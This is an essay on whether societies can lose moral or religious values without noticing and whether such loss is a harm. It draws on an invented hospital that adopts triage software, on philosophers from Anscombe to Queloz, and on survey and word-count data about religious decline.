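# Whether a society can lose moral or spiritual values without noticing, and whether such a loss is a harm

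## What it means to lose a value without noticing

Value loss occurs when a society stops holding, understanding or acting on a value it once had. The value may be moral, such as the conviction that people owe help to strangers in need, or spiritual, such as belief in a God who hears prayers. Such losses often cause public argument, but a value might also disappear without anyone noticing. This possibility raises the questions of whether such unnoticed loss can really happen, particularly as automated systems take over decisions that people used to make, and whether it would be a harm if nobody felt it.

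In an invented example, a city hospital has a committee that meets whenever two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Its members argue about whether to prefer the younger patient, the sicker one or the one who arrived first. A chaplain sits with both families before and after the decision. Then the hospital buys software that ranks patients by their chance of survival. The ranking takes seconds, and more patients live. The committee meets to review the rankings for a few years, then meets only once a year, then stops. The chaplain retires and the hospital does not replace her. Two generations later, the staff think of allocating beds as routine administration and no longer see it as a moral question.

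### Four things that can go

This hospital has lost several things that are easy to confuse. The most obvious is a belief or commitment. The old committee held that every patient had an equal claim to a hearing, and the chaplain believed that God cared for the patient who did not get the bed. Their successors hold neither view.

A society can also lose the concepts that people need in order to think a moral or religious thought. This is called concept loss, and it can happen while the words survive. A hospital's admission form may still have a box marked "dignity", for example, which a clerk ticks when the patient has a private room. Concept loss differs from loss of belief, because a patient who has only stopped believing what the chaplain says about dignity can still say what she no longer believes. If she has lost the concept, she can't disagree with the chaplain because she doesn't understand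 the claim.

After enough late nights, the committee's members had also learned to distinguish a family's best argument from the one made most eloquently. Without practice, this kind of moral judgement could weaken, a process called moral deskilling, even while everyone still professed the old beliefs.

The sense that the question matters has also gone. A doctor in the later hospital may reason well about fairness, and do it every evening with her children, without ever thinking that fairness applies to the bed list.

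A person can lose part of a single commitment and keep the rest. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that a person who values something for its own sake believes it is good, is prone to certain emotions about it, feels that those emotions are fitting, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, agrees with many philosophers that the belief can exist without the rest, and argues that the rest can also exist without the belief. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional football is a waste of time but starts following the German team while living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup. He is downcast when the team loses, is not at all ashamed of this, and for a while does not realise that he values football.

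The hospital's staff could sincerely agree that every family deserves a hearing while neither feeling nor doing anything about it, and a questionnaire about their beliefs would not show that anything was missing. Rafael's case also suggests that if a person can start to value something without being aware of it, he can presumably stop in the same way, though Kubala does not draw this conclusion.

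### A new answer, or no question

In the invented hospital, people have stopped asking who deserves the bed. If the committee had instead come to prefer the sickest patient where it once preferred the youngest, it would have given a new answer to the same moral question.

Psychologists can measure the difference. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attitudes that people hold as matters of taste, convention or moral imperative. Rather than deciding in advance which issues are moral, researchers in this tradition ask people how far their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, or rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong, typically on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". A person's position and its moral weight can therefore change independently. A committee member who switches from youngest-first to sickest-first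 and scores at the top of the scale both times has changed her position but still sees the issue as a moral one. If she instead goes on favouring the youngest while her score sinks to the bottom, she has stopped seeing it as a moral issue, even though her position is the same.

The middle category, convention, probably describes the later hospital best. People call breaches of convention wrong, but in the way that driving on the left is wrong in the United States and fine in Britain. A nurse who overrode the ranking would still be told she had done something wrong, but "wrong" would now mean that she had broken the protocol.

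The moral weight people give an issue changes over time. Skitka and colleagues point to smoking, which was once a matter of taste but has increasingly become a moral issue over the last 50 to 60 years. They use "demoralization" for the opposite process, in which an issue loses moral weight, and describe it as important but little studied. Zhang's 2025 review of the field, *Moralization*, still lists it as a task for future research. *Tweaking the Moral Temperature*, one of the few direct attempts to study it, examined how Americans might come to see female circumcision as less of a moral issue and male circumcision as more of one.

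This research follows individuals whose attitudes change, so it doesn't fully apply to the hospital, where a value could be lost without any individual's attitude changing. The committee's members could keep their convictions until they die, while their successors never acquire them. Demographers call this cohort replacement.

People can also stop asking a moral question because the situation that raised it has ended. In the early 1960s Seattle had too few kidney machines, and a committee of a lawyer, a banker, a union leader, a housewife, a minister, a government worker and a surgeon chose who would get dialysis. Ordinary citizens had never before had to make such decisions, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. Panels elsewhere in the country did the same work until 1972, when, according to Governing, the public insurance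 programme Medicare began to pay for the treatment and it became far more widely available. Americans largely stopped asking who deserved a dialysis machine because the shortage had eased. The shortage has not eased in the invented hospital, which still has one bed and two patients.

### Three ways for a loss to go unnoticed

A loss is unnoticed when the people concerned do not perceive it, or perceive it as a change but not as a loss. This covers three situations, and a researcher would have to look for each differently.

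In an *unseen* loss, nobody notices the change. The hospital's staff assume that the hospital has always used a score to decide who gets the bed, and nobody reads the old minutes. To detect the loss, someone has to compare what people believe about the past with the records.

In a *piecemeal* loss, each person sees too little of the change. A nurse who arrives in the software's third year sees the committee go from four meetings a year to two. A porter who starts a decade later sees the chaplain's post become part-time. Each compares what she sees with the hospital she first knew, so nobody sees the whole change. Ecologists call this a shifting baseline, because the standard of what is normal changes along with the thing it should measure. The test for a piecemeal loss is to compare people who started at different times.

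In an *uncounted* loss, everyone sees the change but nobody thinks of it as a loss. The hospital announces the end of the committee in its newsletter, and the staff are delighted because they hated the meetings. Their delight may be reasonable. Kubala observes that when people value a thing only as a means, they give it up without a sense of loss once they can get the same goods another way. If the committee was only ever a way to fill beds, the staff have nothing to regret. But if they also valued, for its own sake, the hearing it gave each family, their delight needs another explanation.

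In *Unwiederbringlich verloren* ("irretrievably lost"), the German sociologist Andreas Reckwitz (2023) argues that modern societies depend on a promise of progress that experiences of loss do not fit. People therefore describe losses as collateral damage of progress or as a temporary interruption, and social mechanisms encourage forgetting or turn a loss into a private affair. The retired chaplain who grieves alone in her flat would be an example of a loss made private. Because she grieves, the loss is not wholly unnoticed, though the hospital has not noticed it.

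Concern about AI tends to mix these situations. In *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Markus Rüther warns that whole domains of meaningful activity may erode as machines take over the tasks that gave people's lives meaning, with nobody to blame and nobody noticing until it is too late. "Until it is too late" implies that people do notice in the end, which fits a piecemeal loss better than an unseen one. Rüther describes a possibility and a way to analyse it, but documents no case. He also cautions against treating every automated task as a catastrophe. Once it is clear which task a machine has taken over and what value was lost with it, he would judge the extent of the loss by asking whether the system replaces the task entirely, whether people keep a veto, and whether the change is permanent. In the hospital example, a doctor who could override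 the ranking, and sometimes did, would still be asking part of the old question.

### What people hold dear and what is worth holding dear

The word "value" can mean what people hold dear, as when a sociologist lists a society's values, or what is worth holding dear, which is usually what a philosopher means when asking whether something has value. Kubala warns against assuming that the two match, because people find themselves attached to things that have no positive value.

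The Seattle committee shows how much a society's values can differ from what is morally good. Its members judged patients by their social worth, according to a Los Angeles Times (1991) account published three decades later. They favoured men with steady jobs, small children and good wives over the wives themselves, unmarried people, people of colour and anyone slightly eccentric. Those preferences were values in the sociologist's sense. When hospitals stopped ranking patients that way, they lost a value in the neutral sense that a patient loses a fever.

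"Value loss" is a neutral term here and leaves open whether people should have held the value. In ordinary speech, a loss is something to regret, and calling a change a loss in that sense assumes a standard by which things were better before.

In *Loss*, Reckwitz (2024) writes that a loss has to be experienced as one, which happens only if people were attached to what has disappeared and judge its disappearance negatively. An unnoticed loss is impossible on this definition. The definition has a serious purpose, because Reckwitz wants sociologists to study what people themselves go through instead of joining the cultural critics who have lamented the loss of community, virtue or meaning since the eighteenth century. Those critics judge from the standpoint of the observer. Anyone who tells contented people that they have lost something is doing the same, and should explain to them what standard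 is being used.

The need to say what standard makes a change a loss arises soonest with uncounted losses. A historian can report fairly neutrally that the committee closed and that the staff were pleased. If she adds that they *failed* to see the closure as a loss, she implies that they should have. She might be relying on the old committee's standard, her own, or one she thinks applies to everybody, and choosing among these is a separate problem.

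### Bad, and bad for someone

Many philosophers think a change can be bad without harming anyone, since harm is always harm to somebody. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* names two leading accounts. On the comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, an event harms her if it causes her to be in a bad state. Suppose a hospital replaces the committee that allocates beds with software, and a patient dies because the software ranked her second. If the committee would have given her the bed and she would have lived, then introducing the software harmed her on the comparative account, even if it saved ten others.

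In a variant of the example, every patient and every relative fares at least as well under the software as they would have under the committee. Somebody might still think that a hospital where no one deliberates about who lives is worse than one where people do. That would be an impersonal loss, one that makes the world worse without making any particular person worse off.

Many people find the idea of an impersonal loss baffling because they assume that no situation can be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. The philosopher Larry Temkin named this assumption "the Slogan". In *Harmful goods, harmless bads*, Temkin (1993) found it in many arguments in philosophy and economics, nearly always unstated, and claimed that people agree about it less than they seem to. As *Welfare and Outcome* (2002) reconstructs it, his main strategy is to argue that no theory of welfare is plausible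 both as an account of what is good for a person and as an account of what makes an outcome good. The same article objects that part of this case repeats old arguments, and that the dispute over whether only mental states matter has never been settled. So anyone who claims that losses without victims are possible, or that they are impossible, needs to argue for it.

### Why the two questions are independent

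Whether people notice a loss does not settle whether it harms them. The Seattle question ended publicly, and its ending seems to have harmed no one, except perhaps whoever would otherwise have received the money.

In the opposite case, suppose the hospital's software ranks patients who live alone too low for beds, because such patients tended to arrive late and very ill in the past. Some of them now die for lack of a bed. A committee used to arguing about fairness might well have spotted the pattern, but the present staff do not look for it because they see no question of fairness. These deaths are harms on any ordinary view, even though nobody misses the committee.

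That case is easy because the harm comes from the consequences of the loss. If the software made no such mistakes, it would be harder to say whether losing the question was a harm in itself. The answer would depend largely on the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects how that life feels from the inside. But an unnoticed loss can be harmful even under this requirement. Relatives who have never heard of a hospital chaplain may have a lonelier night in the corridor because the hospital has none, and they feel the loneliness without knowing that anything is missing.

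Whether a society has lost a value without noticing and whether that loss is a harm are separate questions, so evidence that answers one may not answer the other. Surveys and counts of words in old books can show that a belief or a term has declined. To learn whether anybody noticed, researchers need field studies and experiments that compare people's perceptions with an independent record. Observing people as they use AI can also show whether their judgement weakens once a machine makes the decisions. None of this establishes harm without some view of what makes a life go well. That view has to come from argument, though facts about deaths and loneliness can inform it. People's own contentment is the hardest evidence to interpret, because it suggests they have not been harmed but is also what we would expect to find if they hadn't noticed a loss.

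## Philosophical accounts of moral and religious concepts that disappeared

Several philosophers have argued that whole societies go on saying "ought", "sin" or "Christian" after losing the ideas that these words used to express, and that people don't notice the loss because the words are still in use.

### A word that outlives its concept

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she argued that philosophers' notion of what a person "morally ought" to do made sense only while people believed in a God who lays down laws. Calling an act wrong then meant that God forbade it, which added something to calling it unjust or unkind. She thought Protestants had largely given up this belief at the Reformation, but people kept saying "ought" with the same special emphasis, and by her own day it had become a word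 of "mere mesmeric force".

Anscombe compared the situation to one in which people still spoke of "criminals" after abolishing and forgetting criminal law and criminal courts. In *Nietzsche, Kierkegaard and Anscombe on Moral Unintelligibility*, the philosopher James Conant (1996) imagines a future utopia where everyone behaves so well that nobody needs courts or police. People there still call a bad umpire "criminal" and understand each other, since the word now means something like "outrageous". They run into difficulty only if they also want the word to imply, as it once did, that someone broke a law, because they no longer have laws.

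An obvious objection is that ordinary people make sense when they talk about obligation. R. W. Beardsmore cited a trade unionist who feels obliged to respect a picket line and a doctor who feels bound to answer a call at night. Union membership and the rules of the profession explain these obligations without mentioning God. Peter Winch added that a usage can outlast the circumstances that first gave it sense and still mean something, and that the only way to find out whether it does is to look at how people use the words now.

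Conant accepts all this but thinks it doesn't refute Anscombe's claim, which was narrower. Anscombe accepted obligations that come from actual rules, and she accepted saying that people ought to be truthful or just. She objected to the idea of an obligation that comes from no rule or particular virtue but is still supposed to override everything else. Professional rules cannot create such an obligation. In Conant's example, doctors in Nazi Germany could be obliged to do one thing when they ought to have done another.

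To refute Anscombe, a critic would have to show that secular people have a coherent idea of an overriding obligation. Conant would start from Kant's view, which Anscombe dismissed as absurd, that each person gives the moral law to himself. If Kant was right, the moral "ought" has a new foundation, and people who use it have lost much less than she thought.

Alasdair MacIntyre made a much wider claim in *After Virtue* (1981). He hypothesised that our moral language is made up of fragments of older schemes, above all Aristotle's, in which "good" depended on a shared view of what a human life is for. He compares our situation to an imagined world in which the public blames scientists for environmental disasters, mobs burn down laboratories and lynch physicists, and a new government ends science teaching. Later generations try to revive science from half-chapters, single pages and instruments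 that nobody knows how to use. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston, children recite what is left of the periodic table, and nobody realises that what they are doing is not science.

His main evidence is that modern arguments about war, abortion and justice never end, because neither side has a way to weigh the other's premises against its own. But people who share a concept can also disagree about it forever if the question is hard enough.

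MacIntyre also drew a historical parallel with Polynesia, where Captain Cook's sailors learned that men and women were forbidden to eat together because it was "taboo", but could get no further explanation. MacIntyre suspected that the islanders no longer understood the word themselves. In support, he argued that the Hawaiian king Kamehameha II had abolished the taboos easily in 1819. This evidence is weak. Sailors who barely spoke the language were poor judges of what the islanders understood, and the abolition was less easy than MacIntyre supposed, since the king's cousin Kekuaokalani took up arms for the old system and died in battle that December.

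Conant warns against conflating Anscombe's argument with MacIntyre's. Anscombe tries to show that one notion does not fit with the rest of our moral vocabulary, so she needs most of that vocabulary to be intact. If all of it were in fragments, as MacIntyre suggests, she would have nothing to compare the faulty notion with.

### Religious words without a religious life

A society can lose a religious concept while its members still practise the religion. Søren Kierkegaard thought that almost nobody in the Denmark of the 1840s was a Christian, though almost everybody there considered themselves one. His neighbours had been baptised, lived in a Christian country and went to church on Sundays. But as Conant explains his view, words such as "faith", "obedience" and "revelation" have a religious meaning only within a life that they shape. His neighbours wanted the words to apply to the lives they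 already led, and the words then kept little more than a solemn tone.

In Nietzsche's parable of 1882, a madman runs into the marketplace on a bright morning with a lit lantern, crying that he is looking for God. Many of the bystanders do not believe in God, and they laugh. He tells them that they have killed God and that the news has not yet reached them. They stare at him, and he smashes the lantern and concludes that he has come too early.

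The bystanders know that they have stopped believing in God. They think they have given up one belief and kept their morality as it was, so they do not notice what else they have lost. Conant takes Nietzsche to mean that the death of God will be complete only when people realise that they can no longer make sense of many of the values they imagine they live by.

In "What Are Poets For?", a 1946 lecture, Martin Heidegger took from the poet Hölderlin the idea of a "destitute time" from which the gods have fled. He claimed that his own age had become so destitute that people could no longer recognise God's absence as an absence. He made an exception for poets such as Hölderlin and Rilke, who he thought could still detect traces of the departed gods. But Heidegger offers no way to tell whether people have failed to notice a loss or have lost nothing, since contented unbelievers would look the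 same in either case.

In 1961 the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch wrote that people were suffering "a general loss of concepts", especially of a moral and political vocabulary. She connected this loss with the decline of religion and the rise of science, according to Clarke's *Language Lost and Found*, a review of Niklas Forsberg's book of the same name. Part of what had gone was prayer, which Murdoch called "a great loss". Hämäläinen explains in *Murdoch on ethical formation in a changing world* that Murdoch thought a good moral life requires people to set aside their self-centred fantasies and attend to others as they are. Worship used to give them practice in this. People who stopped praying lost that practice along with their belief, though they may have had good reason to give up only the belief.

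Murdoch thought the damage could be repaired. She recommended meditation, or even sitting quietly, and wanted adults to teach it to children. Her account is easier to assess than Heidegger's because she names something people did, how it helped them and what might replace it. She did not show that people who prayed saw their neighbours more clearly.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who is not a believer, said in his speech "Faith and Knowledge" (2001) that something was lost when, in secular language, sin became guilt and an offence against God's commands became an offence against human laws. Someone who wants forgiveness also wishes to undo what he did. A court can punish him and compensate his victim, but it cannot undo the offence or do anything for victims who have died. Believers could hope for the resurrection of those victims. Habermas thought some religious ideas had been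 translated successfully, such as the idea that God made human beings in his image, which became the idea that all people have equal dignity.

In a later essay, "An Awareness of What Is Missing", Habermas recalled the 1991 memorial service for the Swiss writer Max Frisch. Frisch, an agnostic, had chosen a church in Zurich but wanted no priest or blessing. Habermas took this as a sign that secular society has found no adequate replacement for the religious funeral. Someone who chooses a church because nothing else seems suitable has noticed a gap, even if he cannot say what would fill it, so this loss is only partly unnoticed.

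Nietzsche's bystanders believe what Charles Taylor, in *A Secular Age* (2007), called a "subtraction story". Such stories explain the modern secular outlook as what remained once people had shed their illusions. Taylor objects that people had to build this outlook over centuries, including its confidence that human beings can create a just order and its demand for benevolence towards strangers everywhere. His criticism also weakens stories of pure loss, because a list of what disappeared is incomplete if people were building new moral concepts while they dropped old ones.

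### The Crow, who noticed

The Crow of the western United States lost their way of life within a single lifetime, and they were aware of the loss. Near the end of his life, in the late 1920s, their chief Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened." The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) centers on those words.

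According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lear takes Plenty Coups almost literally instead of reading him as simply depressed. A Crow warrior won honour by "counting coups", notably by planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. There was no hunting or war on the reservation, so nothing a man did with a stick would be counting coups, even if he planted it in the ground as before.

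Hubert Dreyfus, commenting on Lear's book, distinguished between a way of life that has become impossible and one that has become unintelligible. In an example of Lear's, a customer who orders a buffalo burger after the last buffalo has died can't have one, but everyone understands the order. In a future without restaurants, nobody could order anything, whatever they said. If the government had only banned war, a Crow warrior could have defied the ban and died trying to count a coup, but in fact the Crow could no longer even try to count one.

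Counting coups had become "unintelligible" only in the sense that it no longer made sense to do. Plenty Coups still understood the practice well and could explain it to a visitor. He could notice the loss because he remembered the concept after losing any use for it. One Crow woman said that she was trying to live a life she did not understand, which she could hardly have said without another life to compare it with. Someone born on the reservation two generations later might not have felt this way.

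The loss was also hard to miss because so much of Crow life depended on war. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, reported that children took their names from a famous man's exploits, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that people prayed mainly for success in war. The New York Review of Books contrasts this with modern societies, where a violinist whose profession vanished would suffer badly but could still be a spouse, a churchgoer or an activist. If that is right, a modern society could lose one set of concepts with much less disturbance, because people would still have many other roles.

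The Crow could respond because they noticed the loss. Plenty Coups had dreamed that his people's way of life would end and that they might survive by imitating the chickadee, a bird that learns by watching others. He led them into farming and urged the young to attend universities. On Lear's reading, he also gave courage a new meaning, since it could no longer consist in refusing to retreat from a stick. It now meant facing, without despair or self-deception, a future that nobody could yet describe. The word again stayed in use after its old meaning was lost, but this time the people who used it could see the change.

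Lear works from a single remembered sentence, which Plenty Coups, as an old man, told to a white writer, and he presents his reading as an account of what Plenty Coups could have meant.

### How a concept loses its hold

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that reflection alone could lead people to give up "thick" concepts such as chastity, blasphemy and cowardice, which describe an act and evaluate it at the same time. Matthieu Queloz's *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) develops Williams's idea that people live by such concepts only as long as they have confidence in them. Someone with full confidence in the concept of chastity treats the fact that an act is unchaste as a reason against it, and also feels ashamed of doing it. A person can have one response without the other, as when they still feel guilty about an act they no longer think is wrong.

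People can easily stay confident in their way of thinking when they know of no alternative. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, how much he would have to pay them to eat the bodies instead. They said they would not do it for any sum. He then asked the Callatiae, who ate their dead fathers, what they would take to burn them, and they begged him not to speak of such horrors. According to Queloz, a comparison like this threatens people's confidence when they can find no independent reason to prefer their own way of thinking to the other.

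Williams argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. Suppose a villager knows that her neighbour is chaste. Her belief is true and rests on facts that anyone there could observe. She then reads about societies that get by without the concept, can't find a good reason to keep it, and gradually stops thinking about people in that way. She has not discovered that she was wrong about her neighbour, and she could still say whom the word fits. But she now views the concept as an anthropologist views a foreign custom, and Williams concludes that she no longer knows something she used to know.

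Many philosophers have found this baffling. Queloz defends it by distinguishing "engaged" from "disengaged" use of a concept. Oscar Wilde, questioned at his trial about a story, could have agreed in a bored voice that it was blasphemous and added that nobody should judge art in such terms. He would have applied the concept correctly without letting it guide him. The villager no longer lives by the concept, though a critic can still reply that she has kept her knowledge and lost only an attitude.

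Queloz argues, against Williams, that people can also come to know through reflection that a concept is the right one for them in their circumstances, which strengthens their confidence in it. He also doesn't think that losing a concept is always a misfortune, and gives the example of a young man who outgrows an insulting slang term that he used to apply with great accuracy.

The villager knows what she is giving up, but the loss could go unnoticed in the next generation. Queloz points out that keeping a concept alive takes collective work, because adults have to train children to think in its terms. If she and her neighbours never teach their children to think about chastity, the village loses the concept as the children replace their elders. Williams also allowed that a society may drift away from a concept, and he mentioned chastity as one that modern societies have given up, lost hold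 of or drifted away from over the past two centuries.

### How anyone could describe the loss

All these accounts face a difficulty that Conant raises at the start of his essay. A philosopher who tells readers that they have lost a concept has to say which one. If the readers can follow the explanation, they understand the concept and so have not lost it. If neither they nor the philosopher can understand it, nobody can say which concept was lost.

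Conant answers on Anscombe's behalf that she was exposing an illusion of meaning, not describing a damaged concept. He illustrates this with an example from another of her papers. A child who wants back a cake he has eaten wants something he can't have. If he hears a bang and wants to have the very same bang again, he seems to be making a similar request, but nobody has given the words "have it again" a use for bangs. The words sound meaningful only because they work for cakes. Likewise, "morally ought" sounds meaningful because it once worked within a system of divine law.

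On this approach, the philosopher has to persuade speakers until they no longer want to use the expression. That removes the contradiction, but it leaves Anscombe with little reply to someone who has heard her argument and still insists on meaning something by "morally ought". The approach also assumes that the older concept once made sense, and a philosopher needs some access to that concept to show this.

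One way to get access to a seemingly lost concept is through people who still have it. Conant thinks that Anscombe's argument allows for some Jewish and Catholic believers still using the concept of divine law. Kierkegaard expected his readers to recognise by their own standards that they were not Christians, so he must have thought they still had some idea of what a Christian was. The philosopher may also be a disengaged user like Queloz's Wilde, able to explain a concept that he doesn't live by. This is a good reply, but it implies that the concept has become rare, or is known only from a distance, and has not disappeared.

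Old texts are another source of evidence about lost concepts. MacIntyre and Anscombe both went back to Aristotle, and Murdoch to nineteenth-century novels. Queloz gives the example of *thumos*, in and with which the ancient Greeks said they thought and felt. A modern scholar can learn from Greek texts to tell true statements about *thumos* from false ones without thinking she has one herself. But familiar words can mislead readers. Hämäläinen notes Murdoch's observation that people often miss how much has changed because the words stay the same while the concepts change. The people in MacIntyre's story have pages of real physics and misread them. A philosopher who relies on old books should be able to explain why he isn't making the same mistake.

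An outsider might see what the people themselves cannot. Conant suggests that someone with no religious life can understand a religious concept as an anthropologist would, so far as she can imagine living the life in which it has a point. But an observer who understands the concept only through imagination may misjudge its worth to those who lived by it.

Forsberg takes the most drastic position, that philosophers share the loss. In his view, Murdoch did not know the language she wanted people to recover and could only make them suspect that their words had stopped working. Clarke finds this hard to reconcile with Murdoch's books, in which she sets out a detailed view of goodness and attention and asks which concepts people may never have had.

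Forsberg's own example is the word "research", which means exploring without knowing what will come of it. Academics now have to justify their research by its usefulness, and he thinks they have become confused about the point of their work. His diagnosis requires that many people suppose the meanings of words are permanently fixed, but Clarke doubts that many people do.

Describing a lost concept does not explain why people are worse off without it, a problem Cora Diamond took up in "Losing Your Concepts" (1988). People judge by the concepts of their own time, so it is not obvious from what standpoint anyone could compare past concepts with present ones. Her discussion depends on what it is to have a concept. A biologist may be able to sort *Homo sapiens* from every other species without error, but understanding what a human being is also involves taking part in a life in which human beings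 matter to one another in particular ways.

This suggests that a vocabulary can be judged by whether it is adequate to the life its own speakers still lead, without a standard taken from the past or from an outsider. The mourners at a funeral like Frisch's may feel that something needs saying and find no words for it. But the test works only where the need has survived. If people lost the concept, the practice and the feelings together, they would feel no strain, so the most complete losses would leave the least evidence in anyone's experience.

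### How common the loss is

None of these philosophers can say how many people have lost a concept. Anscombe drew on Hume and the moral philosophers of her own time, and people outside philosophy may never have shared their difficulties with "ought". Kierkegaard judged most Danes without surveying them. Their arguments can show that concept loss is possible and what it would involve, and they may convince a reader that she has lost a concept herself. To go further, as Conant says, someone would have to examine each alleged loss separately, with close attention to how the people accused of it talk and think.

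Measurements of religious decline cannot by themselves establish whether a society has lost its spiritual values. Kierkegaard's neighbours would all have told a pollster that they were Christians. An atheist who follows Murdoch's advice to sit quietly every morning would be counted as having lost her religion, though she may have kept more of what prayer once gave people than those neighbours had.

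## Surveys and word counts on religious and moral decline

Surveys can show how many people worship, pray or call themselves religious, and how quickly those numbers change. The numbers can fall a long way without any adult losing faith if believers' children often grow up without believing.

Suppose 80 percent of one generation believe, half of believers' children become believers, and unbelievers' children never do. Then 40 percent of the next generation believe, and 20 percent of the one after that. The population as a whole changes more slowly because several generations are alive at the same time. The table follows three adult generations of equal size, starting from a time when 80 percent of each believed, with 30 years per generation.

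| Percent who believe | Oldest generation | Middle generation | Youngest generation | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After 30 years | 80 | 80 | 40 | 67 |
| After 60 years | 80 | 40 | 20 | 47 |
| After 90 years | 40 | 20 | 10 | 23 |

Belief among all adults never falls by as much as one percentage point a year. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of up to three points, so it could not reliably detect a single year's change. A woman from the last generation in which 80 percent believe, who mixes mainly with people her own age, would find at eighty that as many of her friends believe as when she was twenty.

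Sociologists had often described Europeans as "believing without belonging", meaning that they kept their faith after they stopped going to church. Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, tested this idea with data from sources including the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people year after year. If the idea were right, parents should have passed on belief more reliably than belonging. According to *Religion in Britain*, they passed on both equally badly. Only about half of parents' religiosity reached their children, while children of parents without religion almost always had none either. The decline came from differences between generations, not from people losing faith as they aged or from the whole country changing its mind at once. Voas later wrote in The Conversation that two religious parents in Britain have roughly a 50/50 chance of passing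 on their faith.

Even a few children of unbelievers coming to believe would matter in the long run. If 5 in every 100 did (a figure chosen only for illustration), the share of believers in successive generations would be 80, 41 and 23 percent, and it would eventually level off at about 9 percent, where as many children join as leave.

Adults do sometimes change their minds about religion, but this doesn't affect the totals if as many gain faith as lose it. Voas wrote in the Church Times (2018) that gains and losses during adulthood had been roughly in balance. Americans change religion more often. According to Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025), 35 percent of U.S. adults have switched religions since childhood, and Christianity has lost more people than it has gained. Some of these switches are also cases of parents failing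 to pass on their faith, as when a girl from a Baptist family gives up religion at seventeen.

### Which part of religion goes first

Younger people are less religious than their elders in most countries, though not always in the same respect. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) used Pew surveys from 2008 to 2023 to compare adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries on three measures. In the average country, 40 percent of adults attended worship every week, 54 percent considered religion very important in their lives, and 88 percent identified with a religion.

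In Senegal, a very religious country, the young differ from the old only in attending services less. In Denmark, a very secular one, few people of any age attend, and the young differ mainly in being less likely to identify with a religion. In countries between these extremes, the young attend less, consider religion less important, and are less likely to identify with one. Stolz and colleagues infer that successive generations give up the most demanding parts of religion first, starting with weekly worship, then religion's importance to them, and finally their religious identification.

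They link this to the idea that children believe adults who back up their words with actions that are hard to fake. Parents who teach their children a religion but no longer attend Sunday services are less convincing than parents who still attend.

A single survey can't show whether young people will stay less religious than their elders or become religious later. Stolz and colleagues therefore also examined 17 countries that had taken part in at least five rounds of surveys between 1981 and 2022. They found the same order, but the fit was far from perfect, and South Africa became more religious on all three measures. They estimate that the whole process takes close to 250 years. Because they had only 40 years of data, they had to assume that all countries follow the same path at the same speed, which they say could prove wrong. Israel and post-communist countries with an Orthodox or Muslim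 tradition, such as Russia and Tajikistan, do not fit the pattern. Mainly Muslim countries have so far shown only the first two steps. It also remains unclear from the study what starts the process, though automation is one candidate.

If the sequence is right, people still identify with a religion after they stop living by it, as Kierkegaard complained the Danes did. Stolz and colleagues also expect people to justify each step to themselves. A woman who stops going to church might say she can be a good Christian at home. Her son, who rarely thinks about religion, calls himself a Christian by tradition, and his daughter drops the name but says she has good values. Each of them gives up one thing and feels that the essentials are intact. The loss would be piecemeal, but Stolz and colleagues derive this pattern from their model and have not shown that families actually talk this way.

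### A pause in the United States

Religious decline in the United States has recently slowed or stopped. Pew ran its large Religious Landscape Study in 2007, 2014 and 2023–24. In the latest study, 62 percent of adults were Christian, a share that had been fairly stable since 2019 after years of decline. The share with no religion, 29 percent, had also stopped growing, at least for now. Forty-four percent prayed daily, well below the 2007 level but almost unchanged since 2021.

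Newer surveys show similar results. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI, 2026) surveyed 40,000 adults during 2025 and found almost the same shares of Christians and unaffiliated people as the year before, with no increase in weekly worship. Pew's *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults* (Cooperman, 2026) found no clear evidence that any birth cohort Pew can follow over time has become more religious in recent years.

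Given that finding, the stability seems unlikely to last. Young American adults are far less religious than old ones. If no cohort becomes more religious as it ages, the total has to fall as the old die, unless the people now reaching adulthood are about as religious as those they replace. Pew Research Center cites this age gap as one reason to expect further decline, along with evidence that people raised in a religion seem less likely to stay religious than they used to be. A temporary influence could hide the effect of cohort replacement, which at the speeds in the table would lower the total by only two to four points in five years.

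Voas sees no religious revival in Britain. Humanists UK's *Non-religion is the new normal* (2026), which draws on the long-running British Social Attitudes survey, reports that six in ten people under 35 have no religion. Humanists UK campaigns on behalf of non-religious people, but Voas, commenting on the same survey, also says that each generation is less religious than the one before, a trend he calls "quiet quitting".

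People can lose their religion and keep some of their beliefs. Pew found that 83 percent of Americans believe in God or a universal spirit and 86 percent believe that people have a soul. Since 29 percent have no religion, at least 12 percent must believe in God or a universal spirit without belonging to a religion. These people lost their religious affiliation first and kept some belief. One would not expect this order from the work of Stolz and colleagues, though they measured the importance of religion to people rather than their beliefs. They regard this kind of spirituality as a halfway stage in becoming secular. It might also be a spiritual value that has survived outside the churches, and we can't tell from the surveys which description is better.

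### Counting moral words

No pollster asked people about their values in 1900, so researchers who want to go back that far have turned to books. Google has digitised millions of them, and anyone can look up what share of their words a given word made up in each year.

In *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America*, Kesebir and Kesebir (2012) expected moral words to become rarer as Americans became more individualistic. They found that general terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" declined over the century. Of 50 words for particular virtues, such as honesty, patience and compassion, 74 percent declined significantly. The news site Motherboard quoted their conclusion that people "simply do not think/talk/write about morality and virtue as much anymore."

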